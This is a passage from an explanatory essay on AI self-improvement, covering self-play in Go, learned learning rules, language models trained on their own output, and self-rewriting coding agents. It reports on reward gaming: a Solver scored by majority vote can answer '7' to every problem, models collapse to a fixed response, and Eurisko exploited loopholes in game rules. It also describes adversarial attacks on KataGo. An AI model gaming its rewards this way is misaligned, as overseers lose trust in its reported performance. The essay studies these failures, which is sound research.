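| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Won 155, lost 6 and drew 839 against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi (Japanese chess) | 24 million | 12 hours | Won 91% against Elmo |
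| AlphaZero, Go | 140 million | 13 days | Won 61% against AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero's training times were short because it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate its games. One chip would have needed about five years for the nine hours of chess training.

Progress slowed as play got stronger. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs, after about four hours, and the remaining five hours of training added little. AlphaGo Zero passed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after only 36 hours, but its best result required a network twice as deep and six times as many games. People chose to make the network deeper, and the training loop could not have made that change itself.

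The self-taught program is the clearest demonstration so far that a system can start weak and still pass human level. It began by playing random moves, and it learned without examples of good play or a population of programs. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a similar network to copy human experts. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

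AlphaGo Zero used selection in one step: a newly trained network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test and kept updating a single network, and it became at least as strong. This comparison roughly tests whether the loop works without selection, although the two programs also differed in other ways. Selection still happened outside the loop, since the researchers had tried and abandoned other designs before arriving at this one.

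AlphaZero's self-improvement wasn't recursive in any sense that would support an intelligence explosion. Each gain helped with the next in a limited sense, because a better network produced better games to learn from. But the learning rule, the search method and the size of the network stayed the same throughout a run, and further gains took more computation. AlphaZero also started from random weights when it learned chess, so its skill at Go didn't help.

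People made the improvements to the loop. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the programmer David Wu introduced KataGo, which needed about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable systems. Wu found the changes that saved computation by thinking about Go and training, then testing his ideas. In 2020 DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero while learning its own model of how each game works, so its search didn't need the rules, though the real rules still decided who had won.

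Compared with Eurisko, AlphaZero's result counts slightly against the view that recursion is the important ingredient. Eurisko could rewrite its own methods but soon needed help, while AlphaZero went from random moves to playing better than any person without that ability. The rules of the game, which were outside the system, scored AlphaZero's play without error, and the gradient gave the direction in which to change millions of weights at once, whereas Eurisko had to guess at changes to pieces of code.

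Comparing Eurisko with AlphaZero isn't fair, because computers had changed so much. Eurisko spent 1,300 hours on Traveller. Even at a million operations a second, that is about 5 × 10¹² operations, which one of AlphaZero's 5,000 game-playing chips could do in a fraction of a second. Perhaps Eurisko would have gone further with more computing power, though Lenat's own explanations don't suggest that speed was the problem. Go is also a much easier domain than mathematics or AI research, because its rules never change, every game ends with a definite winner, and a computer can simulate the whole game.

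### Rivals and blind spots

Self-play works less well in some games. In StarCraft II, players can't see most of what their opponents are doing, and strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. A program that always trains against its latest version may learn to beat rock, then paper, then scissors, and end up where it began.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained AlphaStar in a league. It had three main players, one for each of the game's factions, and nine "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the main players or in the league as a whole. The league also kept frozen copies of earlier players, bringing the total to almost 900 players by the end. The main players trained most often against opponents that gave them trouble. After 44 days of training, AlphaStar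 ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

Here a population did help. Each active player improved by gradient training, with old copies among its opponents, and winners didn't replace losers by leaving more descendants. This makes the league less evolutionary than it first looks, although it does suggest that a single line of systems can need varied opponents to avoid cycling through the same strategies. AlphaStar also had a much stronger start than AlphaZero, since it first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games.

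Go had a similar problem. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo searching deeply enough to be superhuman, even though it lost to human amateurs. It let KataGo build a group of stones in a ring, then surrounded the ring. KataGo seemed not to detect the danger until it was too late to save the group. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without computer help.

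The fault was hard to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences, including repeated training against new attackers and a different kind of network. Newly trained attackers still beat each defence most of the time.

KataGo's judge was right about the winner of every training game, but this weakness mattered in almost none of those games, because neither side was trained to look for it. KataGo's training therefore failed Schaul's second condition for a closed system, that its experience must cover everything the observer cares about. "Superhuman" describes results against the usual opponents, and a self-improving system could pass every test it sets itself while keeping a flaw that a fairly weak adversary can find. It isn't obvious that evolutionary selection would do better, since the attackers that found the flaw also came from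 gradient training, with a different goal.

### Learning the learning rule

AlphaZero's designers chose its fixed learning rule. Researchers have also tried to make systems that find better learning rules for themselves, using both evolutionary selection and gradient-based optimization.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used selection, starting with empty programs and a list of basic mathematical operations. Each program had three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from the answers. The system took a few programs from the population at random, copied the best one with a small change, and removed the oldest in the population. Good algorithms were as rare as one in 10¹² candidates even for a very simple task, but the search still rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent. On a simple image-sorting task, its best algorithm reached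 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed network of similar size.

It is worth noticing what selection found here. Starting from nothing, it invented the gradient, much as natural selection invented brains that can learn.

Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in the *Nature* paper *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used gradients instead. In most reinforcement learning, people write the formula that turns experience into changes in the agent's weights. Here, a second neural network does the job. It takes in the agent's recent actions, predictions and rewards, and produces the targets that the agent should move towards. If *η* stands for this second network's weights, *θ* for the agent's weights and *J* for the reward the agent goes on to earn, then

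∇*J*(*η*) = (∂*θ*/∂*η*)ᵀ ∇*J*(*θ*)

The right-hand factor measures how the reward depends on the agent's weights, and the other measures how those weights would change if the learning rule changed slightly. Their product, called a meta-gradient, gives the direction in which to change the rule. Tracing an agent's entire training backwards would take too much computation, so the calculation covers only a short run of recent updates.

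The rule learned from 57 Atari games outperformed the best human-designed rules on those games and, more importantly, on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used in its training. Another version, trained on 103 environments, did better still on some other unfamiliar tests. By the standard used here, this process is directed improvement. Many agents trained in parallel to supply the experience, but none of them reproduced, and the meta-gradient improved a single learning rule step by step.

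This partly answers the objection that gradients can't find a better design because source code has no gradient. If the learning rule is a network instead of code, gradients can be used to improve it. How far this goes is unclear. The second network could change what agents learn to predict and how, but people had fixed the framework in advance, including the agents' networks and the method for calculating the meta-gradient.

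The comparison with AutoML-Zero also does not show that gradients are better than selection at this job, because AutoML-Zero started with much less, worked on far smaller problems and had to discover things that were built into the 2025 system.

The 2025 system comes closer to recursion than AlphaZero did, because it produces a better way of learning. But Oh and colleagues didn't report using the new rule to discover the next one, which would be the experiment to run. If the second discovery took less computation than the first for an equal improvement, with the same environments and equipment, that would be a recursive gain without selection.

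### Plans for learning without human data

AlphaZero's method also works on some problems that aren't games but are similar enough to them. DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which Fawzi, Balog and colleagues presented in 2022, treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a single-player game. In arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices with 47 multiplications, beating the record of 49 from 1969. In 2023 another version of AlphaZero, AlphaDev, found shorter routines for sorting a few numbers, which programmers then added to a standard C++ library.

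Neither system learned from human solutions. Since neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, a program like AlphaTensor could even slightly reduce the computation its own training needs. But a one-time reduction doesn't sustain a loop of self-improvement. Both problems also had an exact way to score an answer, and people had first turned each one into a game, which was arguably the step that took the most ingenuity.

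David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, now wants to do without such restrictions. He left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. He aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the main model for the project.

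Silver set out the reasoning in a 2025 paper with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, on what they call the "Era of Experience". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, they predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience, which will eventually far exceed the supply of human data. The agents would learn continuously for months or years and use world models, internal simulations that predict an action's results.

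The difficulty is finding a way to judge the system's performance. Silver and Sutton suggest taking rewards from measurements in the world, such as a person's heart rate or a student's exam results. These are harder to corrupt than a score the system keeps for itself, but they arrive much more slowly than the results of Go games. AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games a second in its first run, while a student might sit an exam once a term. A good world model could supply practice between measurements, as MuZero's did. If the model is wrong, though, the agent will get better at acting in a world that doesn't exist. Eurisko did something similar when it exploited loopholes in the Traveller rules with tactics that would be disastrous for a real navy.

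Investors don't seem deterred. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest first funding round. Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on discovered learning rules, has joined to run reinforcement learning, along with two others who worked on AlphaStar. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company will train on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The company had no established commercial product in April, according to Exame, and its news since then has been about chips and hiring.

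Sutton has also started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, a general learner can't be a closed system like AlphaZero. It could do without human data, but it would need constant input from the world and would learn only as fast as the world responded.

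As of December 2026, no system has started from random weights and reached human level across most intellectual work without human data. The most capable systems learned from human writing, so they didn't start from little, but this training gave them the broad knowledge that Lenat thought Eurisko lacked.

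## Language models trained on their own output

AlphaZero could learn without human data because the rules of Go determined who had won each game. A language model starts from human writing, and most of the tasks people give it have no rules that determine whether it succeeded. Researchers have still built similar loops since about 2022, training language models on their own output.

### One round of the loop

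Suppose a model writes 100 answers to some hard maths problems. Thirty are right, 50 contain mistakes that the judge can spot, and 20 contain mistakes that it can't. One round has four steps:

1. The model writes the 100 answers, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. The judge rejects the 50 with mistakes it can spot.
3. The loop keeps the other 50, of which 30 are right.
4. Gradient training makes the model more likely to write answers like those 50.

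If the training works perfectly, the model is now right 60% of the time. In the next round it writes 60 right answers and 40 with mistakes the judge can't detect. The judge rejects none of them, so accuracy stays at 60%. After the first round, only a better judge would raise it further.

Some loops give each answer a weight instead of keeping or rejecting it. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model writes answer *y*, and *w*(*y*) is the weight, perfect training gives

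*p*′(*y*) = *p*(*y*) *w*(*y*) / *w̄*

where *w̄* is the average weight. Biologists use the same equation for natural selection, with *w* as fitness. But the competitors here are answers rather than systems, so this is still directed improvement with a selection step inside it.

STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) used the most reliable kind of check, comparing a model's answers with known ones. The model wrote out its reasoning on common-sense questions, then trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Its accuracy reached 72.5%, compared with 60% when the same model trained on the answers alone. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues had a model grade its own answers without an answer key. Over two rounds, the share of its answers that beat GPT-4 Turbo's rose from about 10% to 20%.

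### Training without a judge

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tried the loop without a judge. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model only on the replacement, and repeated this. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours, an example of what is called model collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) cites a proof that collapse is unavoidable when models train only on synthetic data, which fits Zenil's theorem about lost variety.

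The main reply is that nobody has to throw the original data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurs if each round's output joins a growing pile that still includes the real data. A simple case shows why this might work. Suppose each model only has to estimate one number, such as the average length of a sentence, and each new dataset adds a random error with variance *σ*². If new data replaces old, the errors accumulate in a random walk, which is how *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the process, and after *n* rounds the variance is *nσ*². If all the data stays in the pile, the *n*th dataset is only 1/*n* of it, so its error counts for 1/*n* as much. The total variance is then

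*σ*² (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

which never exceeds 1.65*σ*². After 100 rounds, the variance is 1.63 times *σ*² with the pile and 100 times *σ*² without it, even though real data makes up only 1% of the pile by then.

Researchers disagree about whether accumulating synthetic data alongside real data prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which collapse persists when the two are mixed, and another that argues accumulation only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the amount of synthetic data accumulated can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. Some of the disagreement is over the definition of collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as a model producing the same token every time, while other researchers count any loss of quality. Accumulation seems to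 prevent errors from growing without limit, but it doesn't prevent milder damage.

This is only partly reassuring for self-improvement. The accumulated data keeps the model from getting much worse at imitating human text, but any improvement has to come from the judge.

### Generating and checking

A model can be its own judge only if it is better at recognising good answers than at writing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this with the generation–verification gap:

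gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

In the example with 100 answers, the gap is 60 − 30 = 30 points in the first round and zero in the second. The relative gap is the gap divided by the room left for improvement, so in the first round it is 30/70, or 43%.

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families wrote 128 answers to each question and graded each answer. With almost every grading method, the smallest models had no gap on school maths. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters solved some problems but mostly couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With a suitable grading method, each tenfold increase in the computation used for pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, added about the same amount to the relative gap.

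The gap also depends on the task. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and grading its own answers added less than one percentage point. If a model hasn't learned a fact, it usually can't check a guess about it either. Self-grading should help more with small sudoku puzzles, since a finished grid is easy to check, and the same model did go from 9% to 26% by keeping only the solutions it judged correct. But a model with seven billion parameters gained nothing, perhaps because its training data contained plenty of maths marking and very little sudoku marking.

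When Song and colleagues repeated the whole loop, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the size of the model. Some of the apparent improvement in the first round came from learning to write answers in the format the test required.

A model can learn from its own answers even though no new information enters. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain this as "sharpening" in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. A model can quickly calculate the probability it assigns to a given answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers may take an enormous search. Training on the best answers from a partial search stores the results in the model, so it can produce them without repeating the search. Like self-play in Go, this adds the results of computation rather than new facts. The researchers tested the idea by drawing 50 answers per question and keeping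 the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat the usual method of choosing the most probable next word at each step.

Sharpening is limited by coverage, which is how likely the model already is to produce a correct answer. If the model gives a correct answer once in a hundred tries, 50 tries have a 39% chance of including one. If it does so once in a million tries, the chance is 0.005%, so there is almost never a correct answer to keep. There are proofs that filtering works when coverage is good enough, and that reinforcement learning can get around the limit by deliberately exploring unusual answers.

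### Loops that write their own problems

A loop that only filters answers soon runs out of useful problems, because the model either solves each one reliably or never does. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model write the problems too. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out whichever part is hidden. For a program that sorts a list, it might predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

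A proposed problem earns a reward of 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts in which the model solves it, or nothing if *s* is 0 or 1. A problem solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125. The loop began with a single program that returns its input unchanged. Although it practised only on code, a seven-billion-parameter model improved its score on a set of maths tests from 23.9% to 39.1%.

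*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also worked without the interpreter. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes maths problems, and another, the Solver, answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger gets the highest reward when about half the answers agree, which should mean that the problem is hard but within the Solver's ability. *R-Zero* reports that after three rounds, a four-billion-parameter model had gained 6.49 points on maths, and that larger and smaller models also improved at general reasoning.

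SEAL, a 2025 method from MIT, comes closer to recursion. The model reads a passage, writes its own study notes, and trains on them. Its reward depends on how well it then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Training on the passage alone gave 33.5% accuracy. After two rounds of learning to write better notes, the model reached 47%, slightly more than it did with notes from the much larger GPT-4.1. So the model got better at producing changes to itself, which is part of what recursive gain requires. But the questions came from people, and the model tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones.

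### How these loops stall

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds instead of three. Accuracy peaked at round four and began to decline at round nine. To find out why, they trained a small language model on each round's problems and answers and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. This measure of new material reached zero at round three, just before accuracy peaked. It works as a warning sign, but new material isn't always useful, since a page of random digits would score well and teach the model nothing.

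A Solver scored by majority voting can get full marks by answering "7" to every problem, because all its answers agree. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which models trained for a long time on their own majority answers learned to give a fixed response regardless of the question. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), this kind of training at first improves both the answers and the votes, then suddenly fails.

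Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, found that the choice of problems mattered more for stability than the reward. With a strict filter on which problems entered training, every reward they tried kept the loop stable, even one based only on agreement, but none did without it. Surprisingly, when the Solver's reward came from agreement, the loop collapsed faster if the problem-writer had access to the correct answers. Its cleaner problems made it easier for the Solver to settle on the same wrong answers.

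Checking answers perfectly doesn't prevent stalling either. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. A model rewarded for writing hard but solvable theorems learned to write convoluted ones. More than 80% of these had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with under 10% of real theorems, and practising on them helped less with the problems the researchers cared about. To fix this, they had the model write easier versions of problems it hadn't solved, and had another copy of the model, the Guide, score these for relevance and clarity.

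After 200 rounds, this loop had enabled a model with seven billion parameters to solve more of 3,323 target problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters could in four tries. The comparison flatters the small model, which had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes. They also fitted a curve to the share of problems solved, *R*, after *C* attempts:

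*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)ᴮ)

Here *R*₀ is the starting share, *A* is the ceiling, *M* is the number of attempts at the midpoint, and *B* sets how quickly the curve approaches the ceiling. The fitted ceiling was 67.1%, about seven points above ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the Guide it was 65.5%, so most of the gain came from aiming the new problems at unsolved ones. The curve predicts that a third of the problems will stay unsolved however long the loop runs. But this kind of curve always has a ceiling, so the fit can't show that the loop has one.

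The longest run of improvement on open-ended tasks comes from training the judge as well. In Chu, Jeon and colleagues' *J-Zero* (2026), the judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was produced. It learns to prefer the Solver's answer to the Challenger's, since only the Solver practises answering, and an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts to one written in a single attempt. The system improved through all ten rounds, by 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.2 on tasks such as creative writing. With a frozen judge, it did as well for three rounds and then stopped improving. *G-Zero* (2026), which instead trains a model to prefer the answers it writes with the help of a hint, peaked after two rounds in the same tests.

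J-Zero's pairs weren't always right. Chu and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers, and it chose the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first round, but more than half the time from the fourth round on. With a frozen judge, J-Zero still achieved most of the gain, about 82% of it on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. The run was also fairly short. Its ten rounds each included 15 training steps for the Solver, or 150 in total, while the smallest model in *Absolute Zero* took about 200 to plateau.

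| Loop | Starting model | Judge | Where it stalled | Outside input besides pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Answer key | After a few dozen rounds at most | Human questions and answers |
| Self-rewarding models | Llama 2, 70 billion | The model itself | Not tested beyond three models | Human examples of instructions and grading |
| SEAL | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Test questions | Not tested beyond two rounds | Human passages and questions |
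| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 to 14 billion | Python | About 200 steps for the smallest model | Types of puzzle |
| *R-Zero* | Qwen3, 4 billion | Majority vote | Round four of 15 | Instructions to write maths problems |
| Bailey and colleagues | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion | Lean | Fitted ceiling of 67% | Target problems, and two GPT models to filter problems and train the Guide |
| Chu and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | A judge that also learns | No plateau in ten rounds | A ready-made judge |

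"Zero data" therefore means no new data during the loop. Every model in the table had already trained on a vast amount of human text, which is by far the largest outside input. Adding more human text during the loop also seems to help. *SPADE* (2026) describes a system called PasoDoble, whose problem-writer draws on pretraining text. PasoDoble keeps improving beyond R-Zero's plateau.

### New ability or better odds

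These gains might be new abilities, or the models might only have become more reliable at things they could already do. The usual test gives a model *k* tries at each problem and counts it as solved if any try succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving the problem is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

so a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 tries.

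In 2025 Yue and colleagues applied this test to models trained by reinforcement learning with an automatic judge. The trained models did better with one try, but with many tries the original "base" models caught up and sometimes overtook them, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) recounts. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 20% to 100% but lowers it on another from 1% to zero. Average accuracy rises from 10.5% to 50%, but in 256 tries the base model will probably solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only one. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern in their self-improvement loop, which increased success with a few tries and reduced it with many.

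One weakness of this test is that it counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the AIME, a maths contest often used to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 256 times would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once. So a base model's success over many tries doesn't always mean it could do the reasoning.

Researchers at NVIDIA replied in *ProRL* (2025) that the training runs had been too short. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it learned to solve some puzzles that the base model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. But the length of training can't be the whole explanation, because if a model never solves a problem, every attempt gets the same score and more training on that problem alone teaches it nothing.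 It needs easier problems that lead towards the hard one, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* proposes.

The Lean experiment is better evidence because a model can't get a formal proof right by guessing a number. Ordinary reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of the target problems. The loop that generated its own easier problems solved almost 10% of these after eight million attempts, but the ordinary run had stopped at four million.

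As of 2026, it seems likely that reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems mostly makes a base model more reliable at what it can already do, and that a well-chosen sequence of problems can take it further. AlphaZero shows that a model's starting abilities don't permanently limit it. Its network began with random weights and would practically never have played a whole game at a professional's level, but it reached that level through many small steps. Language models may also need a supply of problems that are each slightly too hard for them. A slightly stronger opponent in Go is much easier to find than a slightly harder problem in medicine or AI research that also has a reliable answer.

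### Weaker starting points

The results so far suggest that weak models gain little from these loops, though how they compare with stronger models depends partly on whether gains are measured in points or percentages. In *Absolute Zero*, Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2. But the Llama model started from an average of 16.0, so its score rose by 20%, compared with 16% for the smallest Qwen model.

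In 2025, Gandhi and colleagues studied why Qwen models improve so readily by training a Qwen and a Llama model of the same size on the number puzzle Countdown. The Qwen model improved much more. Even before training, it checked its work, backtracked and set itself smaller goals more often than the Llama model did. When they trained the Llama model on examples of these habits before the puzzle training, it caught up, even if the examples reached wrong answers. This suggests that a self-improvement loop needs to start with a model that has such habits, and that the habits matter more than correct answers.

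Shao and colleagues found that a Qwen maths model gained about 21 points on a standard test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Llama models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so most of Qwen's gain must have come from bringing out what it had already learned, possibly including test problems it had seen in pretraining. A large gain in a loop that starts from Qwen is therefore weak evidence that the model learned much from the loop.

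This evidence fits the idea of a threshold below which self-improvement doesn't start, but it can't show that reaching the threshold requires human data, because the smaller models had not only less data but also fewer parameters and less computation. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested the need for human data more directly by starting two language models from random weights, with no human text to train on.

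One model, the generator, writes programs in a tiny programming language that can in principle express any computation. The programs run and produce strings of bytes, and the other model, the learner, trains to predict the next byte. The researchers rewarded programs whose output would push the learner's weights further in the direction the weights had recently been moving. The idea is that weight changes from useful lessons add up, while those from noise cancel out. The researchers had first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by adding random bytes.

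The learner got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music that it had never trained on, and its error fell towards a floor, following a power law in the computation used. It also learned to pick up simple tasks, such as reversing a string or adding numbers, from examples. Random programs in the same language worked much less well. The generator found a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds.

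They also came close to measuring recursive gain. They collected programs from generators at different stages and trained new learners on the same amount of data from each stage. Programs from later stages produced better learners, so the loop had improved its own training data. But the new learners didn't go on to train better generators, so the result doesn't show that the loop gets better at improving its generators.

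Cowsik and colleagues explain the results by splitting what a model needs into facts about the particular world and patterns that turn up everywhere, such as copying and repetition. They write the error as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ + *C*/*U*ᵞ

where *N* is the size of the model, *D* is the amount of information about the world, *U* is the amount of general structure, and the other letters are constants. Self-play can increase *U* but not *D*, so the error eventually stops falling at a higher level than it would with human data. No amount of it will tell the learner what "Lisbon" means.

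This is the best evidence so far that a language model can begin to improve from almost nothing, but the models are still very far from human level. They got slightly better at predicting bytes, which isn't the same as reasoning, and all had fewer than 25 million parameters. People chose the reward after trying several, and tuned the training settings using samples of real text and DNA. Part of each round's data came from randomly altering high-scoring programs, so the loop used some selection among programs, though never among rival learners.

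## Agents that rewrite their own code, with and without selection

An agent can improve without any change to its model's weights by rewriting its scaffold, the program around the model. A model that can program can edit the scaffold, and the edited agent can make the next edit. Experiments with such agents give the most direct comparison of directed improvement with evolution, because researchers can remove selection from the loop and leave most of the rest unchanged.

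### What a better scaffold can add

Suppose an agent's only editing tool replaces whole files. To correct one line in a thousand, the model has to rewrite all thousand lines, which is slow and gives it many chances to make a mistake. If the agent writes itself a tool that replaces a single passage, later tasks get easier, including editing its own code. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same effect for tools that help an agent inspect a codebase, since the agent also has to inspect its own code. Each improvement could therefore make the next one easier.

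A scaffold relies on the underlying model for its reasoning, so the model's ability limits what any scaffold can achieve. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, saw this when they had an agent improve itself on AIME maths problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The agent could pass questions to OpenAI's o3-mini, which alone scored 87% and 79% on the two tests. The agent averaged only 76%, and editing its scaffold made little difference. In many runs it just passed the question to o3-mini, and the researchers suspect that some of the reasoning steps it added to its scaffold interrupted the model's own reasoning. Scaffold editing has helped most on long tasks with many steps, and when the original scaffold was poor.

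### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. If *I*ₜ is the improver after *t* rounds, *L* is the language model and *û* is the average score of the programs that an improver produces, then

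*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ(*û*, *I*ₜ, *L*)

so each improver writes its successor.

In the test task, a program had to predict the labels that a hidden rule gives to ten-bit strings, using examples that included some wrong labels. The average score rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral, an open model. GPT-3.5 had started slightly higher than GPT-4, at 65% compared with 61%, but only three of its 25 runs gained 3% or more.

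GPT-3.5 often generated reasonable ideas but implemented them in code that was too simple or wrong. One strategy made random replacements in a few lines, which did little harm to a short puzzle solution but broke the longer improver. Some of its improvers accidentally returned the program they received unchanged, which ended all progress.

This is good evidence that a loop of this kind works only if the model is above some threshold of ability, mainly programming skill. The threshold may not be fixed, since Zelikman and colleagues think a bigger budget or a better starting scaffold might make up for a weaker model. There was still a similar gap between models in *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents. The results rarely matched human-built scaffolds, and most of the exceptions came from the leading companies' proprietary models.

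The loop's scores also came fairly close to measuring recursive gain, because they show how well an improver improves other programs. One improver developed on the bit-string puzzle did better than the original improver on five unfamiliar tasks. On a set of logic problems, it raised the score to 75%, compared with 21% for the original. But as Zelikman and colleagues point out, an improver that is better at improving puzzle solutions isn't necessarily better at improving itself, and they didn't separately measure how well it improved itself.

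The loop keeps only one improver at a time, so it counts as directed improvement. But GPT-4 often proposed using selection inside the improver. Most often it suggested keeping the best few attempts and building on those, and it also suggested genetic algorithms. A system that can choose its own search method may well choose an evolutionary one.

### A single line of coding agents

The agent that Robeyns and colleagues built, SICA, works on real software. They tested it mainly on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bug reports from open-source projects in which hidden tests show whether a fix works. In each round, the best agent so far looks through the records of earlier versions, thinks of an improvement and writes it into its own code. The new agent then takes the tests. "Best" means the highest value of

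*U* = 0.5*p* + 0.25(1 − *c*/10) + 0.25(1 − *t*/300)

where *p* is the share of problems solved, *c* is the cost per problem in dollars, up to 10, and *t* is the time in seconds, up to 300. An agent that solves 50% of the problems at $2 and two minutes each gets 0.60. One that solves only 40%, but at $1 and one minute each, gets 0.625 and would make the next edit.

The share of bugs fixed rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in computation. It fell from 44% to 27% in round 13, then reached its peak in round 14. A bad edit does limited damage in this loop because the best agent so far makes the next edit, rather than the latest one.

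Each score comes from only 50 tasks and so has a standard error of about seven points, but the overall rise is too large to be noise. The rise overstates how much better the agent got at programming, because the agent had five minutes per problem and much of the early gain came from editing files faster.

SICA keeps its earlier versions, but only the best one produces a successor, so it is close to directed improvement with a test for rejecting bad edits. It also got stuck, as one would expect of a single line of descent. Robeyns and colleagues found it hard to get original ideas from the agent. The first ideas in a run tended to shape the later ones, so a poor early suggestion, such as caching open files, was often followed by variations on it. The researchers didn't measure recursive gain, which would have required a second run in which the original agent made all the edits.

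### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine does include that comparison, along with one that removes the archive. It replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests, and it keeps old agents as possible parents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started it with one simple agent, powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose only tools ran commands and viewed or overwrote whole files. It then repeated this loop 80 times:

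1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed, including the hidden tests, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
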